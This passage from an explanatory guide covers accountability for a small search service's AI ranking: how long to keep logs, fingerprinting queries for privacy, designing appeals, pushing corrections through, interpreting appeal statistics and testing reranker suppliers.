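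For written answers, the log needs to record every passage the model received, including the ones it didn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) explains that the document an answer cites may not be the one that shaped it.

### How long to keep the log

Search logs can expose users, as AOL's release of queries did in 2006. The French data protection authority, CNIL, considers six months to a year long enough to keep logs of users' activity, unless a legal duty or serious risk justifies more (IAPP's *CNIL releases draft recommendation on retention of traceability data*). The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, a duty that now starts on 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). A regional search engine is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an assistant that screens job applicants could.

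Six months is a sensible choice for the clubs, and the objection period should be the same length. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the same period for disputes about content that social networks have removed.

To protect searchers during those six months, the clubs should never store account names or network addresses with a query. After 30 days, software can replace the words of the query with a fingerprint made using a secret key. If the mechanic objects in month four and supplies the query, the software computes the same fingerprint and finds the matching searches, but staff can't browse what people typed.

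This has two weaknesses. Anyone with the key can test guesses at a query, so somebody outside the search team should hold it. The list of candidates can also reveal a query, for example if every candidate concerns the same illness. For rare queries, the clubs should delete the candidates after 30 days too, unless somebody has objected. The mechanic might then lose the record of an old search, but staff can still rerun the query and keep the new result for the case.

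### Designing the appeal

Publishers, people named on a page and searchers should all be able to object to a search result. The objection form should require the query, the page's address and a sentence on what is wrong, but not proof of owning a website.

Computer scientists use "algorithmic recourse" for cases where a person accepts a decision as correct and wants to know how to get a better one, and "contestation" for cases where the person thinks the decision is wrong (*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026)). Google's reconsideration requests have allowed only recourse. The clubs' form should allow both.

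The reply has to give reasons that help the owner contest the ranking. "With two more links, your page would have come tenth" helps an owner plan, but doesn't show whether the ranking was right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contesting as an attempt to change a past decision, so the objector needs to know how that decision was made. The clubs could tell the workshop's owner that the first stage placed the page 101st, that the reranker only processes the top 100, and that the page never uses the word "repair". Reasons about a single page give a spammer very little useful information.

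*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends a separate appeal unit, reviewers with guaranteed access to the record, fixed time limits and an outside body for second appeals. Small clubs can't staff a separate unit, but a member who had no part in the ranking can review cases, and a library in the next town can hear second appeals.

Access to the record matters most. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body under the EU's Digital Services Act, received no content from YouTube in its first months. It could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

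The clubs could adopt the time limit of 14 business days that the UK expects Google to meet. An accusation against a named person needs a faster first step, such as placing a warning beside the result within two business days while the reviewer checks the evidence.

#### Getting a correction everywhere

Suppose the reviewer agrees with the mechanic. Staff should then:

1. Look for copies, using the fingerprint for exact ones and a few distinctive sentences for edited ones.
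2. Remove the page and its copies, and mark the records so that the next crawl doesn't bring them back.
3. Delete every stored answer whose log lists the page among its passages.
4. Tell anyone who downloads the corpus or shows its results.
5. Run the mechanic's query again the next day and a week later, in several wordings.

Removing an entry from the index may leave its text on disk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) explains that databases for this kind of search often only mark an entry as deleted. The clubs should therefore schedule rebuilds that erase the text.

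*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 trials of deleting records from five database systems. No deleted record came back, but the other results for the same query shifted, even after a full rebuild. The paper attributes this to the deleted record's lasting influence, which is doubtful because it compared the top five results before and after deletion. When the first result is removed, another page always moves into fifth place, so a database that had never held the record would differ from the original in the same way.

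### 400 objections, 60 upheld

In the clubs' first quarter, 400 people object and the reviewers uphold 60 objections, or 15%. That could mean that the engine makes few mistakes or that reviewers reject nearly everything. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that social networks and other platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, and Creatives Unite's *DSA* reports that outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in early 2025. These rates don't settle the question, because those users were mostly contesting the removal of a post or an account, which is easier to judge than a place in a ranking.

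More numbers from the same invented quarter help:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Decided by the end of the quarter | 300 |
| Still waiting | 100, of which 30 are past the time limit |
| Upheld, publishers | 20 of 200 |
| Upheld, people named on a page | 30 of 40 |
| Upheld, searchers | 10 of 60 |
| Rejections that an outside reviewer would reverse | 12 of 60 sampled |
| Corrections still in place everywhere after a week | 45 of 60 |

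The reviewers upheld 20% of decided cases. The outside reviewer disagreed with a fifth of the 60 rejections sampled, which suggests about 48 mistakes among all 240. Because the sample was small, the true number could be from about 30 to 75. If 48 is right, the clubs found 60 of 108 valid objections.

Breaking the objections down by objector suggests a fault in the pipeline, because three quarters of objectors who were named on a page were right. If most of those pages had no known owner, the clubs should stop ranking anonymous accusations highly as well as removing the 30 pages. Next quarter's figures would show whether the change worked.

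A quarter of the corrections failed, probably in stored answers or copies. The clubs also need to check a random sample of uncontested removals, because people can't object to removals they don't know about.

### Swapping the ranking supplier

If the clubs rent their reranker from another company, they should find out how much their results depend on it. They can take 1,000 varied queries, save the 100 candidates the first stage finds for each, and send the same candidates to the current supplier and a second one. For each query, they can then count the pages that appear in both top tens. Sending the candidates to the current supplier twice shows how much its results vary between identical runs.

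If the average overlap is seven, the choice of supplier decides about three of every ten places on the first page. This doesn't show which supplier is better, so people should rate the pages that differ without knowing which supplier ranked them. Overlap also doesn't measure changes of order. A page that falls from first to tenth still counts as shared, but its exposure under the formula drops from 1.0 to 0.29. The clubs should also compare exposure for groups they care about, such as small independent shops.

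Gruber measured quality and cost rather than overlap, but the prices show how cheap the test is:

| Reranker | Average NDCG | Cost per 1,000 queries | Cost per month at 10,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | 0.540 | $5.05 | $1,515 |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | 0.540 | $2.84 | $852 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.538 | $0.99 | $297 |

Sending 1,000 queries to the first and the last costs about $6. If switching from Cohere to Perplexity takes an engineer ten days at $600 a day, the savings would cover that cost in about five months. These averages come from English and German benchmarks, so the models may rank differently on the clubs' own queries. Perplexity also publishes this model under a licence that allows commercial use, so the clubs could run it themselves if the service closed.

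The test should count queries that return no ranking. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of Gruber's queries to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidates. One German forum page appeared in 61 blocked queries and in no answered one, so a single page can block every search that retrieves it.

Long pages need a separate test. Cohere's documentation gives two accounts of how Rerank 3.5 handles them, so Gruber placed the sentence that answered a query at different points in a document of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The document scored 0.85 with the sentence near the start and 0.02 with it more than 5,000 tokens in, the same as without the sentence. If a long version of the anonymous page ended with a statement that the police had cleared the mechanic, that statement would not affect the page's score.

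### Common failures

Many records go back only as far as the vendor. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell tools that link an AI answer to its sources, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none offers cryptographic proof of where the documents came from, and that the model writes the citations. If the clubs bought finished results, their log would begin with the list they received, and nobody could tell the workshop's owner where the page dropped out. The contract should require the supplier to provide candidates, scores, model versions and notice of changes. If the supplier refuses, the clubs should tell objectors which steps they can't check.

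A log can also look complete when it isn't. In the experiments for *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the software rewrote some logs with empty lists in place of the results. When it couldn't read a model's decision, it entered a default that looked the same as a real one. Logging software should only add entries, and should write "no answer" when there is none.

Appeals can also go unanswered, often because the form goes to the inbox of someone who has left. The clubs can catch this by sending a test objection every month from an outside address. They should also publish the number of overdue cases, because the percentage of objections upheld leaves out the 30 people still waiting past the time limit.
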